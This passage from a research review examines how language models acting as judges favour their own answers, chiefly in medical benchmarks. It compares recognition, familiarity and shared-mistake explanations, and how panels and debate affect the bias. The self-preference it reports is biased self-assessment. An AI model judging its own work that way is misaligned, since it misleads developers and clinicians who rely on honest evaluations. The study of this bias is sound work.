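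A program can't check such criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models, one from each family, as the reference verdict. They then calculated how far each judge shifts each author's score on a 100-point scale. To get this shift, they subtracted the panel's score for the author from the judge's score, then subtracted the judge's average difference from the panel across all 12 authors. The last column below averages the shifts that the other 11 judges gave the same model.

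| Judge | Own failures it passed | Unrelated models' failures it passed | Ratio | Shift in its own score | Average shift from other judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 | +4.6 | −4.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.1% | 48.4% | 1.16 | +10.9 | +1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.93 | +1.5 | −0.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25.0% | 31.1% | 0.80 | +2.6 | +2.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 | −0.2 | +2.6 |

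Gemma 3 4B has a lower ratio than GPT-5 but more than twice the shift, because it marks about half of all failures as passes. It is a weak judge that matches the panel on only 71% of criteria. It also added 8.5 points to Gemma 3 12B's score and 5.8 points to Gemma 3 27B's.

GPT-5 added 4.6 points to its own score, which could easily decide a ranking of leading models. Most of the −4.5 in the last column comes from small judges that underrate strong models, so it exaggerates how much GPT-5 favours itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a fairer comparison because it is a much more accurate judge. It is unrelated to GPT-5 and added 1.9 points to GPT-5's score, 2.7 fewer than GPT-5 gave itself.

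The Llama models show no sign of favouring themselves. Scout gave itself 2.6 points, about the same as the other judges gave it, and Maverick rated itself almost 3 points lower than the other judges did.

The panel included a model from every judge's family, which could hide some self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues rebuilt the panel without the judge's family, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26, while the other judges' ratios hardly changed. Comparing GPT-5 only with models of similar quality lowered its ratio to 1.38, and on criteria that both it and one other strong model failed, its ratio was between 1.3 and 1.5. Judges whose ratios are closer to 1 are harder to classify. When they were compared only with models of similar quality, Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13 and Qwen 3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95.

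None of these checks establishes whether the panel was right. GPT-5 might correctly accept a statement in its own answer that the panel members failed to identify as correct, and this would count as bias in the ratio. In a separate check against physicians' verdicts, GPT-5 did about as well as the panel members tested, so there is no strong reason to trust any of them over GPT-5.

### Which medical criteria are most affected

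Pombal and colleagues fitted a regression to 211,872 judgments of failed HealthBench criteria to see where judges favour themselves. The effect of self-authorship on the odds of wrongly passing a failed criterion was 6.5 times as large for criteria on suiting the language to a lay or professional reader as for criteria with no assigned theme, though this estimate is very rough, with a range from 1.1 to 38. The effect was about twice as large as for criteria with no theme in both emergency referrals and global health, which covers adapting advice to local conditions. A judge that overlooks a missing instruction to call an ambulance in its own answer makes a serious error, so the result for emergency referrals is worth testing on more than the 400 conversations used here.

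HealthBench also sorts criteria by the quality they measure, such as accuracy, completeness or clear communication, but these categories made no noticeable difference to self-preference. Criteria with negative points were slightly more vulnerable to it, at 1.08 times. The regression showed no self-preference on average across the judges, partly because judges that favour themselves and judges that do the opposite cancel out.

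### Eight models rank each other's medical answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, compares the verdicts of eight newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, and uses no reference panel. Each model answered 620 questions that US physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, a clinical search tool. Each then judged all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order without the models' names. Each judge scored the answers from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst. The ranking didn't have to follow the scores.

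The same models also played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations based on published teaching cases, with a Mistral model as the patient. Each consultation had eight turns, four for each side, and the judges ranked versions of two, four, six and eight turns. Including two smaller tests, the study has 13,760 judgments.

The main measure is Answer Rank Bias:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the author's own judge

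If a judge ranks its own answer 2nd and the outside judges rank it 4th on average, the bias is +2. A judge that writes a good answer and ranks it highly doesn't get a high bias if the outside judges also rank it highly.

On the clinicians' questions, all eight judges favoured their own answers, with a pooled bias of +1.22 places. The average ranks below are derived from the published results.

| Judge | Rank from own judge | Rank from outside judges | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias | Own-answer win rate |
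|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
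| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Answer Score Bias is the average score a model gives its own answers minus the average score outside judges give them. By this measure, GPT-5.6 Terra is the judge most biased against itself, yet it ranks its own answer above 94% of its rivals. This is probably because Terra is a strict judge. It gave its own answers about 3.7 points, compared with 4.4 from outside judges, but it must usually have given other models' answers even less. Answer Score Bias doesn't correct for how strict or lenient a judge is overall, which affects its scores but not its ranks.

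A low own-answer win rate can hide self-preference, because the rate also depends on how good the judge's answers are. Qwen3.5-122B's answers win only 30% of comparisons in its own rankings, but outside judges rank them even lower, and its scores for itself are among the most inflated. In the consultations, its win rate fell from 73% at two turns to 30% at eight as its overall rank fell from first to last, but its Answer Rank Bias was positive at every length.

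Ranks limit how much bias can be measured, because no answer can place higher than first. Outside judges already placed Claude Opus 5 second on average, so its measured bias could not exceed about one place. It reached 0.97 because Opus put its own answer first almost every time. The table therefore can't show that Opus favours itself less than Gemini 3.7 Flash does. The pooled figure of 1.22 places also includes some double counting. A judge that moves its own answer up pushes seven others down, which worsens the outside ranks for those answers. This accounts for one eighth of the pooled figure.

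### Specialty, length and the rubric

The bias depended little on the question's medical specialty and far more on the judge. Across specialties, it ranged from +0.91 places in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine, and shuffling the specialty labels at random often produced differences as large.

In the consultations, the bias was about half as large. It was +0.57 places at two turns, +0.53 at four, +0.62 at six and +0.61 at eight, with no clear trend. GPT-5.6 Sol again had the largest average bias over the four lengths, +0.89, but was much closer to the others.

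Judges generally ranked longer answers higher. After controlling for the author, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher for clinicians' questions and 1.7 to 3 places higher for consultations. Self-preference had no consistent relation to length. When a judge's own answer was longer than usual for that judge, its self-preference was weaker on clinicians' questions but stronger on consultations.

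Removing the five scoring criteria and asking only for a ranking left the bias at +1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions, so the criteria neither cause nor prevent the bias.

The two models in each family also tended to favour each other. Judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it can't show family preference on its own. But if this and the 1.22 figure are both simple averages, together they imply that a judge ranked its own answer about 1.4 places higher than judges from other families did, and the answer of the other model in its family about 1.2 places higher, which would mean the two models share most of the bias.

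This matters in practice because OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical benchmarks, according to a review that Ansari and colleagues cite. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), for instance, used GPT-5 mini as the only judge for HealthBench and as one of two judges for nearly all its other open-ended medical tests. GPT-5.2 ranked first on the open-ended tests but fifth on tests with fixed answers, while GPT-5.1 ranked second on both. Family preference could explain this pattern, but so could these models being better at open-ended answers.

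Judges' preference for models from their own family doesn't always show up in medicine. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a set of Indonesian questions on clinical nutrition, compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with Claude Haiku 4.5's. GPT-4o-mini gave higher scores overall and gave OpenAI's models a further 0.125 points, which could easily be chance. The test included only four OpenAI systems, so it would probably have missed a modest bias.

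### What if the outside judges are wrong?

Answer Rank Bias measures disagreement between judges. Suppose a model favours short answers with one clear recommendation for busy clinicians, so it writes them and, as a judge, ranks its own first. If the other seven models favour long answers, they might rank the same answers fifth, giving a bias of +4. The bias would be the same whether clinicians prefer short answers or long ones. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is clinically better, and their physician review was still incomplete.

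Physicians' comparisons of answers to the same 620 questions provide partial evidence. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenEvidence. They rated GPT-5.5 lowest on all five qualities, and on accuracy its loss rate was 21 percentage points higher than its win rate. When GPT-5.5 judged the same pairs, it strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. On average, its ranking of the four systems was closer to the reverse of the physicians' ranking than to the ranking itself.

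So for one recent GPT judge, the physicians' opinions, which are the most important outside check in medicine, point to a real bias. They don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra have the same bias, because those are different models with different answers. The physicians may also have favoured longer answers. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence ran the survey, which is a reason to be cautious about its own first place, but less of a reason to doubt how GPT-5.5 compares with the other two general models.

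### How much would survive a stricter control?

These results seem to conflict with those of Roytburg and colleagues, who found that only 10.4% of judges' support for their own worse answers was in excess of their support for other models' equally bad ones. If a judge's overestimation ratio is R, the share of its leniency towards itself that exceeds its leniency towards others is 1 − 1/R, so a share of 10.4% corresponds to a ratio of about 1.12.

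Among the 12 judges that Pombal and colleagues tested, the median ratio was 1.07 on IFEval, 1.02 on HealthBench and 1.44 on LiveCodeBench. The first two are no higher than expected for a typical judge under the stricter control. GPT-5 was the outlier, with ratios of 5 to 12 on programming tests that it and another strong model both failed, so more than 80% of its leniency towards itself was in excess of what it showed the other model. On HealthBench, the excess was 23–32%. The conversion is approximate because Roytburg and colleagues averaged the judges' probabilities and mostly used pairwise comparison.

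Ansari and colleagues report no such control, and inaccurate judging alone could produce some of their results. Outside judges rank Qwen3.8-27B's answers 7th on average, while a judge that ranks at random puts its own answers 4.5th on average. If Qwen3.8-27B agreed with the outside judges on seven questions in eight and ranked answers at random on the eighth, its bias would be about +0.31, close to the +0.32 that the study found. Random ranking can't explain why the two GPT models rank their own answers so highly, so the cause is systematic. Outside judges already put GPT-5.6 Sol's answers near the middle, so ranking at random on every question would give Sol a bias of only about +0.2, but the study found +2.94. Outside judges rank Terra's answers better than average, so random ranking would have given it a negative bias.

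## Do judges recognise their own text, or do they favour a familiar style?

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra favoured their own medical answers even though the answers came without names. Researchers have proposed three explanations for this kind of bias:

- Recognition: the judge can tell which answer it wrote, and favours it for that reason.
- Familiarity: the judge favours text that it would have been likely to write, whoever wrote it.
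- Shared mistakes: the judge got something wrong when it answered the question and gets it wrong again when judging, so the wrong answer looks right.

Recognition, familiarity and shared mistakes are different explanations for self-preference, and they call for different remedies. If recognition is the cause, using a different model as the judge solves the problem. If familiarity is the cause, the new judge can still favour a model that writes as it does, such as another model in its family. If shared mistakes are the cause, a new judge with the same gaps in its knowledge will approve the same wrong answers.

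The explanations also make different predictions about what should happen to a judge's preference for its own answer:

| Change to the comparison | Recognition | Familiarity | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the judge's answer but keep its content | Weaker | Weaker | Same |
| Replace it with another model's text that the judge finds equally probable | Weaker | Same | Same only if the text has the same mistake |
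| Tell the judge that the rival's answer is its own | Moves to the rival | Same | Same |

More than one of these could be at work in the same judge. Rewording, the easiest change to make, can't distinguish recognition from familiarity.

### Recognition in news summaries

The recognition hypothesis rests mainly on a 2024 experiment by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise 2,000 news articles, half from a dataset with one-sentence summaries (XSUM) and half from one with three or four short highlights (CNN/DailyMail). They then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which it preferred and which it had written. They also used 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 to pick out its own summaries. The table shows the average probability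 that each model gave to its own summary.

| Judge | XSUM: "I wrote it" | XSUM: "I prefer it" | CNN: "I wrote it" | CNN: "I prefer it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 trained on XSUM to recognise itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 trained on CNN to recognise itself | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
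| GPT-3.5 trained on CNN to find the longer summary | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Without any training, only GPT-4 was good at recognising its own text. When shown two summaries, it picked out its own 73.5% of the time. It did poorly without a second one to compare. When shown a single summary and asked whether it had written it, GPT-4 gave an average probability of 4% for its own summaries and 20% for Llama 2's.

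GPT-4 also preferred its own summaries more strongly than people did. People chose them over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time. But the bias disappeared when Roytburg and colleagues reran these tests with their control, so the summaries are poor evidence that GPT-4 was biased towards its own text.

After training, recognition and preference rose together, even on the dataset that the training hadn't used. Llama 2's results were less consistent. After the same training on XSUM, its scores on that dataset fell slightly, to 0.45 for recognition and 0.49 for preference.

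### What the training can and can't show

Training changed GPT-3.5 but not the summaries it judged, so better summaries can't explain the rise in its self-preference. But recognition may not be the cause, because training also changes other things about the judge. For example, training GPT-3.5 to find the longer summary (last row of the table) taught it nothing about authorship, yet on CNN articles it almost stopped identifying its summaries as its own and almost stopped preferring them.

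Panickssery and colleagues note that these control models fall on the same line as the others, and take this as evidence of a link between recognition and preference. A simpler reading is that a model that has learned to pick a certain kind of summary in answer to one question may keep picking it in answer to the other, since both prompts show two summaries and ask for a "1" or a "2". In the first version of the paper, Panickssery and colleagues point out that length could also be the cue by which a model recognises itself, in which case length isn't a rival explanation. That's fair, but it makes recognition very hard to tell apart from a preference for a certain style.

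The reverse is also possible: a judge may label a text as its own because it prefers that text. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code, and found that this happens often. When models compared two texts side by side, those that preferred their own text more often also "recognised" it more often, and preference accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition, depending on the kind of text. When the other text came from a much stronger model, recognition tended to fall below chance, as it would if the judge claimed the better text as its own.

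Some models, though, seem to recognise their own writing by more than its quality. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well each model would tell its own text from that of an opponent with the same rating on a public leaderboard, and 17 of 23 model set-ups were still clearly above chance.

St. Amand and colleagues also improved on the training experiment. They trained judges on pairs or single texts, then had them rank many models' answers to AlpacaEval prompts, a format unlike the training. GPT-OSS 20B, trained to recognise its own text in pairs, ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen 3 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions. When they trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify Qwen's text as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Qwen, trained to identify GPT-OSS 120B's text as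 its own, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher.

They argue that preference must follow authorship, since a pure preference for style wouldn't have moved to another model. But the training also rewarded GPT-OSS for choosing text written in Qwen's style, and that habit could have carried over to the rankings. The experiment lacks a control judge trained to identify Qwen's text as Qwen's. If that judge came to favour Qwen's text just as much, the preference would not depend on the belief "I wrote this".

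### Familiarity and perplexity

A judge doesn't need to know that it wrote a text to find the text familiar. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text probable. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gives to each of the n words as it reads, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

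Suppose a model gives the three words of "see a doctor" probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. If it gives the words of "ring your midwife" probabilities of 1/32, 1/4 and 1/4, the perplexity is 8. The advice may be just as good, but the model would have been less likely to write it. (In practice the units are tokens, which can be parts of words.)

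Models tend to write text to which they assign high probability, so their own text usually has low perplexity for them. A judge that prefers low-perplexity text in general would therefore seem to favour its own.

Wataoka and colleagues tested this on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity, which is lower for text that is more familiar to the judge, then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the more familiar answer. Four of six older open models favoured familiar answers more than people did, as did several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a follow-up. For four of the six older models, the pattern was about the same whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer, which is what we would expect if judges favour familiar text rather than recognise their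 own.

The results have two weak points. GPT-4 showed by far the strongest self-preference of the eight models measured. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities needed to compute GPT-4's perplexity, so the familiarity explanation remains untested on the model with the strongest bias. Familiarity alone also doesn't guarantee self-preference, because one of the four judges that favoured familiar text excessively, an early open model called oasst-pythia-12b, slightly underrated its own answers even though they were more familiar to it than other models' answers.

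Perplexity also explains little of the self-preference in rubric-based evaluation. When Pombal and colleagues looked only at programs that the judges found highly probable, the judges still passed their own failures 1.48 times as often as other models' failures. Recognition predicted self-preference better. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that the judge identified as its own and lower for the rest.

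By contrast, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined data on "AI-AI bias", the tendency of models to prefer model-written text to human-written text, and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. Models may prefer the way models write in general, which would be a problem for any judge that compares model answers with human ones, including an outside judge.

### Giving both answers the same style

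If style is the cause, rewriting both answers in one style should reduce self-preference. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers to be "attractive" or humorous. They removed DeepSeek-V3 from the reference panel so that it wouldn't judge its own rewriting, and measured self-preference against the panel's win rates, as before.

| Judge | New style | Before | After |
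|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before chat training | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, before chat training | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Self-preference fell by 30% to 61%. For the two large models, this is a change of one or two percentage points on 500 prompts, which could be noise. The larger drop for Llama-3.1-8B is hard to interpret because this measure also counts a weak judge's mistakes as bias. If the rewriting made good and bad answers more alike, the panel's verdicts would move closer to 50%, and the apparent bias of a judge that was guessing would move closer to zero.

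Chen and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations from the UltraChat dataset. Llama's self-preference fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. The developers' chat versions, which had different training data, scored 6.1 for Llama and 7.6 for Qwen. This result is consistent with all three explanations. Two models with the same training will write more alike, which makes their texts harder to tell apart and more equally familiar. They may also come to agree about what a good answer is.

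If shared training data gives two models similar preferences, a judge from another developer may be less independent than it seems, which matters for anyone reusing its labels.

### Changing two words

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, made much smaller edits. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles by choosing an option and giving a short reason. Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong, and discarded verdicts that flipped when the order of the answers changed. Then they replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The first two columns of numbers show how often the judge chose the right answer when its own was wrong, and the last two show how often it identified its own text.

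| Judge | Correct, original | Correct, two words changed | Recognition, original | Recognition, two words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The edits slightly reduced self-preference in every judge. They had much less effect on judges that hadn't written the answer, and human annotators saw no difference in quality across 500 examples, so the edits didn't work mainly by making the answers worse. At least part of the preference must therefore depend on wording, and shared mistakes can't explain that part.

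Mahbub and Feng credit the improvement to weaker recognition. In their five main judges, recognising an answer correlated with wrongly preferring it (0.63). Mistral-Small fits this explanation less well, because it rarely identified its own text, yet it preferred its own wrong answers 73% of the time and improved the most after the edits. Replacing a model's preferred word with a synonym also makes the text less probable for that model, so a preference for familiar text would produce the same improvement.

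Mahbub and Feng found similar evidence in a test on code. They had another model restyle a judge's faulty programs without changing what the programs did. When Llama-3.3-70B compared its own faulty programs with correct ones from GPT-3.5, its accuracy rose from 23% to 55% after the restyling, while the rate at which it recognised its own code stayed at about 14%. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only about 22 cases, but the gain didn't come from any measured drop in recognition.

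### When the style is the same, the content takes over

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. The judges then preferred their own wrong answers more often than before and became better at identifying them, though the recognition and familiarity explanations both predict a weaker preference for a judge's own answer.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that once style no longer separates the answers, the judge picks the one it agrees with. This shared-mistakes explanation accounts for the self-preference that remains after paraphrasing, but not for the increase. The increase may occur because a judge that disagrees with an answer also restates it less convincingly, which makes the paraphrase a weaker case for the right option.

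They then tested whether judges favour their own style or their own answer. Each judge chose between its original, wrong option, with a reason in the rival's words, and the rival's correct option, with a reason in the judge's own words. The three larger judges (two Llama 4 models and DeepSeek-V3) became more likely to choose the correct option over their original one. The two smaller judges became even more likely to choose their original option.

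Large models seem to favour their own prose more than their own conclusion. This would be the clearest evidence that shared mistakes don't fully explain self-preference, but a large model's reason for a correct option is also likely to be a good reason. Having outside judges compare the same mixed answers would show how much of the effect is due to quality.

### Telling the judge who wrote what

Labelling the summaries is a more direct test because it changes only what the judge is told about authorship. Panickssery and colleagues added the source's name to each summary, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the two names swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was 0.73 with correct names and 0.32 with swapped ones, so its preference mostly followed the names. On CNN articles it only fell from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's preference did not follow the names on either dataset.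 GPT-4 may also have favoured summaries labelled "GPT-4" because of the model's reputation, not because the label identified them as its own.

Chae and colleagues avoided names. In the blind test described earlier, their ten judges showed no significant self-preference on average. For the second part of the experiment, they gave each judge 40 pairs of ingredient selections, one its own and one another model's, that it had scored almost equally. The judge then scored each selection on its own, with a note describing it as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half the notes were false. These are the average scores out of seven:

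| Actual author | Described as the judge's own | Described as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The note about authorship changed scores by 0.43 points, while the true author made no detectable difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections described as their own. Compared with their scores without a note, six judges raised scores for "own" selections and lowered them for "another model's". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "own" selections, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for "another model's".

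The effect also appeared with real text, but it was weaker and less consistent. After a separate model had rewritten research proposals into a common style, describing a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points out of ten but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

Chae and colleagues interpret these results as evidence for recognition over familiarity, because each model's selections were distinctive but didn't receive higher scores until the label appeared. A simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But the ingredients were ready-made, so no judge saw its own wording, and the blind result is weak evidence about the role of perplexity. It does suggest that sharing the author's taste in content isn't enough to produce self-preference, at least in the average judge.

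### Why names had the opposite effect in medicine

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, by contrast, labels seemed to reduce the bias. The eight judges ranked answers to 200 of the clinicians' questions twice, with and without the authors' names. Showing the names reduced the average bias from 1.24 places to 1.15. Bias fell for most of the judges, though only Claude Opus 5's change was statistically clear on its own.

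The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. All the names in the medical study were true, and true names also had little effect in the summary experiment, where GPT-4's self-preference on XSUM was 0.71 without names and 0.73 with them. The medical answers already contained whatever cues produce a bias of more than one place, so adding a correct name may have made little difference. Chae and colleagues used selections with almost no such cues and nearly equal scores, so a label could have a large effect.

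A model name is also a weaker signal than "your own selection", because a judge may not know which model it is itself. Names give all eight judges the same information about reputation. If that makes them agree more about which models are best, the gap between a judge's own ranking and the outside ranking will shrink, even if each judge still favours itself somewhat.

Developers should still hide authorship from judges, though this won't remove most of the bias. Hiding authorship matters more when a model revises its own drafts, because the prompt often labels the draft as the model's own.

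### An experiment that would separate the explanations

When judges aren't told who wrote a text, familiar style is the best-supported cause of self-preference. It is consistent with the results for synonym edits and restyled code, and with judges' similar treatment of familiar text by other authors. It also fits the medical rankings, where judges seemed to favour the other model in their family almost as much as themselves. There is good evidence that judges respond to authorship when told about it, but much weaker evidence that they work it out for themselves and then act on it. Shared mistakes probably explain many of the wrong verdicts on questions with a correct answer, including some unrelated to self-preference.

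None of these studies holds both familiarity and mistakes constant. A suitable test would run Roytburg and colleagues' control with a stand-in answer that reaches the same wrong conclusion as the judge's own and to which the judge assigns the same probability. Human experts would confirm that the two answers are equally bad. If the judge still favoured its own answer, recognition would be the most likely cause. If it treated the two alike but favoured both over a less probable answer with the same mistake, the cause would be familiarity. If it favoured all three equally, the mistake alone would explain the preference.

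Much of the data already exists, because Roytburg and colleagues have run their control with stand-ins that reached the same wrong answer. The three large Qwen and Llama models that still favoured their own answers are open-weight, so anyone with the hardware can compute the perplexity of every answer and check whether the preference remains among answers to which the judge assigns equal probability.

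## Are labels better when several models or agents produce them?

Adding judges with different preferences can partly offset one judge's bias toward text in its own style. But extra judges help less than independent ones would, because models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes. Debate between judges can also make their verdicts less stable.

### Voting, debating and reviewing

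Most multi-agent labelling uses some variation on a panel, a debate or a final judge. The two answers to the postpartum question can again serve as an example. Answer A is general, and answer B explains prescriptions and urgent help.

On a panel, several judges read the question and both answers without seeing each other's verdicts. A program then takes the majority vote if the verdicts are choices, or the average if they are scores. If two judges pick B and one picks A, the label is "B preferred".

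In a debate, the judges respond to each other. The first judge might give answer A a 7 and answer B an 8, with reasons. A critic then argues that A is better because B names a drug although the user's medical history is unknown. The first judge keeps or changes its scores, and this can repeat for several rounds. The label is either the first judge's final verdict or a vote among all participants.

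A final judge, often called a meta-judge, reads verdicts and reasons that other judges wrote independently. It then selects the best verdict or writes its own, and the other judges do not reply.

### How much self-preference a panel removes

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) make the standard case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They replaced GPT-4 as the judge with three smaller models from different developers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5), which together cost less than a seventh as much. In the main test, the judges saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. The table shows each judge's agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa, on three question sets.

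| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best single panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets but was hardly better than its own best member. GPT-4 was oddly weak at this task. Adding an instruction not to "overthink" to its prompt raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, which closed most of the gap with the panel. The panel had a clearer advantage in ranking chat models, where its scores correlated at 0.92 with the public Chatbot Arena ranking, compared with 0.88 for the best single judge.

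Verga and colleagues also compared each judge's estimate of a model's accuracy with the human estimate. On one set of harder questions, each model that also served as a judge received its most generous score from itself. Across the harder sets, the panel's errors had a standard deviation of 2.2, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the single judge whose errors varied most. This spread is indirect evidence about self-preference, because a judge's errors can vary for many other reasons. Pombal and colleagues measured self-preference directly on IFEval and found that a panel drawn from five model families reduced it but did not eliminate it.

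Some self-preference can remain after a majority vote. Suppose two answers are equally good, and a judge that wrote one of them picks its own 70% of the time instead of 50%. If two unbiased judges that choose at random join the vote, the first judge's answer wins 60% of the time, so the bias is halved. But if one of the two added judges comes from the same family and favours that answer just as much, the answer still wins 70% of the time and the vote does not reduce the bias. This matters because the eight judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* seemed to favour the other model in their family almost as much as themselves.

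A panel can also be unfair to models whose developers have no judge on it. If three developers each have one judge, and each judge favours its own developer's models to the same degree, their models may still be ranked correctly against each other while a fourth developer's model drops below them. For this reason, Verga and colleagues, who had no judge from Mistral, included two Mistral models among those they evaluated.

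The method of combining verdicts can also change the result. In *K-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol came first because its own low scores for Claude Opus 5 pulled down Opus's average. If each judge had voted for the best model instead, Opus would have won with the other two judges' votes. A majority vote keeps one judge's extreme scores from deciding a close contest, as they can with an average, but it ignores how far apart the scores are.

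### Building a preference dataset

Arif, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *The Fellowship of the LLMs*, used several models both to write answers and to choose between them. Their workflow goes like this:

1. Take a prompt from an existing collection and have one model, the generator, answer it.
2. Have a second model review the answer and suggest improvements.
3. Have the generator revise its answer, and repeat the review for a set number of rounds.
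4. Give all the versions to an evaluator, which sorts them into preferred and rejected answers.

The best combination for writing used Llama 3.1 8B as the generator and Gemma 2 9B as the reviewer. Its answers won 71.8% of comparisons against Llama alone and 73.8% against Gemma alone, although another language model judged the comparisons.

To choose an evaluator, Arif and colleagues tested six models as single judges and in all 57 possible panels of two to six models. They used kappa to measure how well each judge and panel agreed with people on three datasets.

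| Evaluator | FairEval | PandaLM | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.327 | 0.688 | 0.410 |
| Best panel on FairEval | 0.428 | 0.604 | 0.395 |
| Best panel on MT-Bench | 0.273 | 0.636 | 0.429 |

The panel that did best on MT-Bench did worse than GPT-4o on the other two datasets. The best of 57 panels on any one dataset will also look better than it is, because some of its lead is luck, and FairEval has only 80 questions. Arif and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o alone was the most consistent evaluator. Several models helped to write the answers in their workflow, but they favour a single judge for the labels, with whatever biases that judge has.

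Other projects take their labels from a panel of judges. The dataset behind MTDEval, an evaluator for multi-turn dialogue, has labels from five judges for about 11,000 dialogues. Using five judges instead of one helps less if they are often wrong about the same dialogues.

### Does debate improve the verdicts?

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provided much of the early evidence for debate. All the debaters in a group were copies of the same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, with different roles such as critic, psychologist or member of the general public. They responded in turn, each with access to what the others had already said, and then voted without having to reach agreement.

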